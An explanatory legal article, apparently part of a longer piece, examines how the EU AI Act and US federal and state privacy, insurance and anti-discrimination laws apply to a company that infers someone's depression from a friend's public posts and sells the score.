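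The EU's AI Act of 2024 could also affect the sale, more likely through its ban on social scoring than its ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools. The emotion ban probably doesn't apply because the Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the company reads text. The social scoring ban covers systems that evaluate people over time using their social behaviour or "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. Omar wrote his post to talk to friends, and pricing Nadia's life insurance is arguably an unrelated context. But insurers have always assessed health, so a court might see the score as ordinary risk assessment based on bad data.

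Even if the sale is legal, AI systems that price life and health insurance are on the Act's high-risk list. People can ask for an explanation of some decisions that rely on such systems. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them. On 7 May 2026, negotiators reached a provisional deal on changes to the Act, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

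### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

The main American medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health information only when certain organizations hold it. Its privacy rule covers health plans, most healthcare providers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and contractors who handle patient data for any of them. It doesn't cover a company that scores strangers from public posts, or a life insurer, so HIPAA gives Nadia and Omar no rights against either business. But if a hospital hired the company to score its patients, HIPAA would protect those scores, even if they were calculated from the same posts.

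### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, covers companies outside medicine. Its definition of consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from non-health information, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The Act treats inferring health data as collecting it. If Nadia lives in Washington, the company would need her consent to create the score and her signed authorisation to sell it. The authorisation must name the buyer and expires after a year.

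Nadia could demand a copy of the score, a list of everyone who received it, and its deletion. Omar would have the same rights over health data about himself. However, the Act exempts some publicly available information, including what a company reasonably believes "a consumer has lawfully made available to the general public". Omar's post may well be exempt. The company would presumably argue that a score built entirely from public posts is public too, but this reading seems strained because nobody has published that Nadia is depressed.

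People can sue under the Act through the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their business or property. A higher insurance premium would probably count, but distress alone would not. The first private lawsuit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerns location data from phone apps, so it doesn't directly address health facts inferred from friends' posts.

Nevada and Connecticut also have laws on consumer health data. Both define that data by whether a company uses it to identify someone's health, which the company in this example does. But Nadia couldn't sue under either law, because only state officials can enforce them.

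### California and the right to delete

California's general privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or "psychological trends". In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that companies must disclose such inferences on request, even those drawn from public sources. Nadia could therefore ask to see her score, but Omar could ask only for inferences about himself.

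Deletion is more complicated because the law's ordinary right to delete covers information that a company collected "from the consumer", and the company collected nothing from Nadia. This weakens her right to have the score erased, even though scoring her without any data from her should be more objectionable. A separate law, the Delete Act, partly fixes this. Since August 2026, it has required data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, to process deletion requests made through a single state website. Nadia could use the site if the company is a data broker, but the exemption for public information could again lead to a dispute about the score.

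California has also acted against a company over implied health information. In July 2025, the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the attorney general alleged that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people had read. Some titles suggested that the reader had just received a diagnosis. This information came from the readers' own behaviour, not their friends'.

### Federal rules on selling scores

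If the insurer uses the score to decide whether to cover Nadia, the score may be a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. She could then ask the company for her file and dispute mistakes in it, and the insurer would have to tell her if it refused her or charged her more because of the report. In 2012 Spokeo, which built profiles from social networks and other sources, paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had sold the profiles to recruiters without following the Act.

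That Act also restricts medical information in reports to insurers, but it defines medical information as information from "a health care provider or the consumer". A diagnosis inferred from Omar's posts comes from neither. Nadia has less protection because other people supplied the data, as with deletion in California.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices generally. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared clients' data with Facebook and other companies after promising to keep it private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp had also told Facebook to use the data to find people similar to its clients and show them advertisements for therapy. But the case was about the broken promises to clients, not the targeting of people who resembled them.

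The FTC's case against the data broker Gravy Analytics, announced with a proposed settlement in December 2024, was closer to the sale of Nadia's score. The FTC alleged that the company had sold inferences about people's medical decisions, religion and politics, drawn from the movements of their phones. Because both companies settled, no court decided whether selling a health inference is unfair. Nadia and Omar could complain to the FTC, but they couldn't sue under this law.

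The company could also challenge state restrictions under the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing what doctors prescribed and their use in marketing. The company would argue that it is drawing conclusions from public speech and selling its opinion. Washington could reply that its law covers nearly all businesses, whereas Vermont's singled out particular users and purposes. A court would have to decide whether that difference is enough to uphold Washington's law.

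### Relatives count, but friends don't

Congress has protected people from some inferences based on other people's illnesses. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) treats "the manifestation of a disease or disorder in family members" as part of a person's own genetic information. Employers with at least 15 workers generally can't request or buy this information or use it to make decisions about staff, and health insurers can't use it to set premiums or decide who is eligible.

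Suppose Nadia's sister and Omar both write that they have depression, and an employer buys a score of Nadia's health based on each post. GINA probably covers the score based on her sister's post, but it does not cover the one based on Omar's, even if that score predicts Nadia's health better. GINA has an exception for some publicly available sources, but under the federal regulations an employer loses it by searching those sources for genetic information. GINA does not cover life insurance, so the insurer that bought Nadia's score could use either post.

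The Americans with Disabilities Act offers some protection in employment. It protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, so an employer who rejected Nadia because of a false depression score could be liable. It also bars employers from rejecting an applicant because of the known disability of someone with whom the applicant has "a relationship or association", which can include a friend. But Nadia would have to prove why the employer rejected her, which is difficult if she has never heard of the score.

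Lawmakers would have trouble extending GINA's approach to friends, because they would have to decide who counts as a friend. GINA covers relatives up to the fourth degree, such as first cousins once removed, whereas a "friend" on a social network may be a stranger. Washington avoids this problem by regulating the inferred health information, regardless of whose posts the company used.
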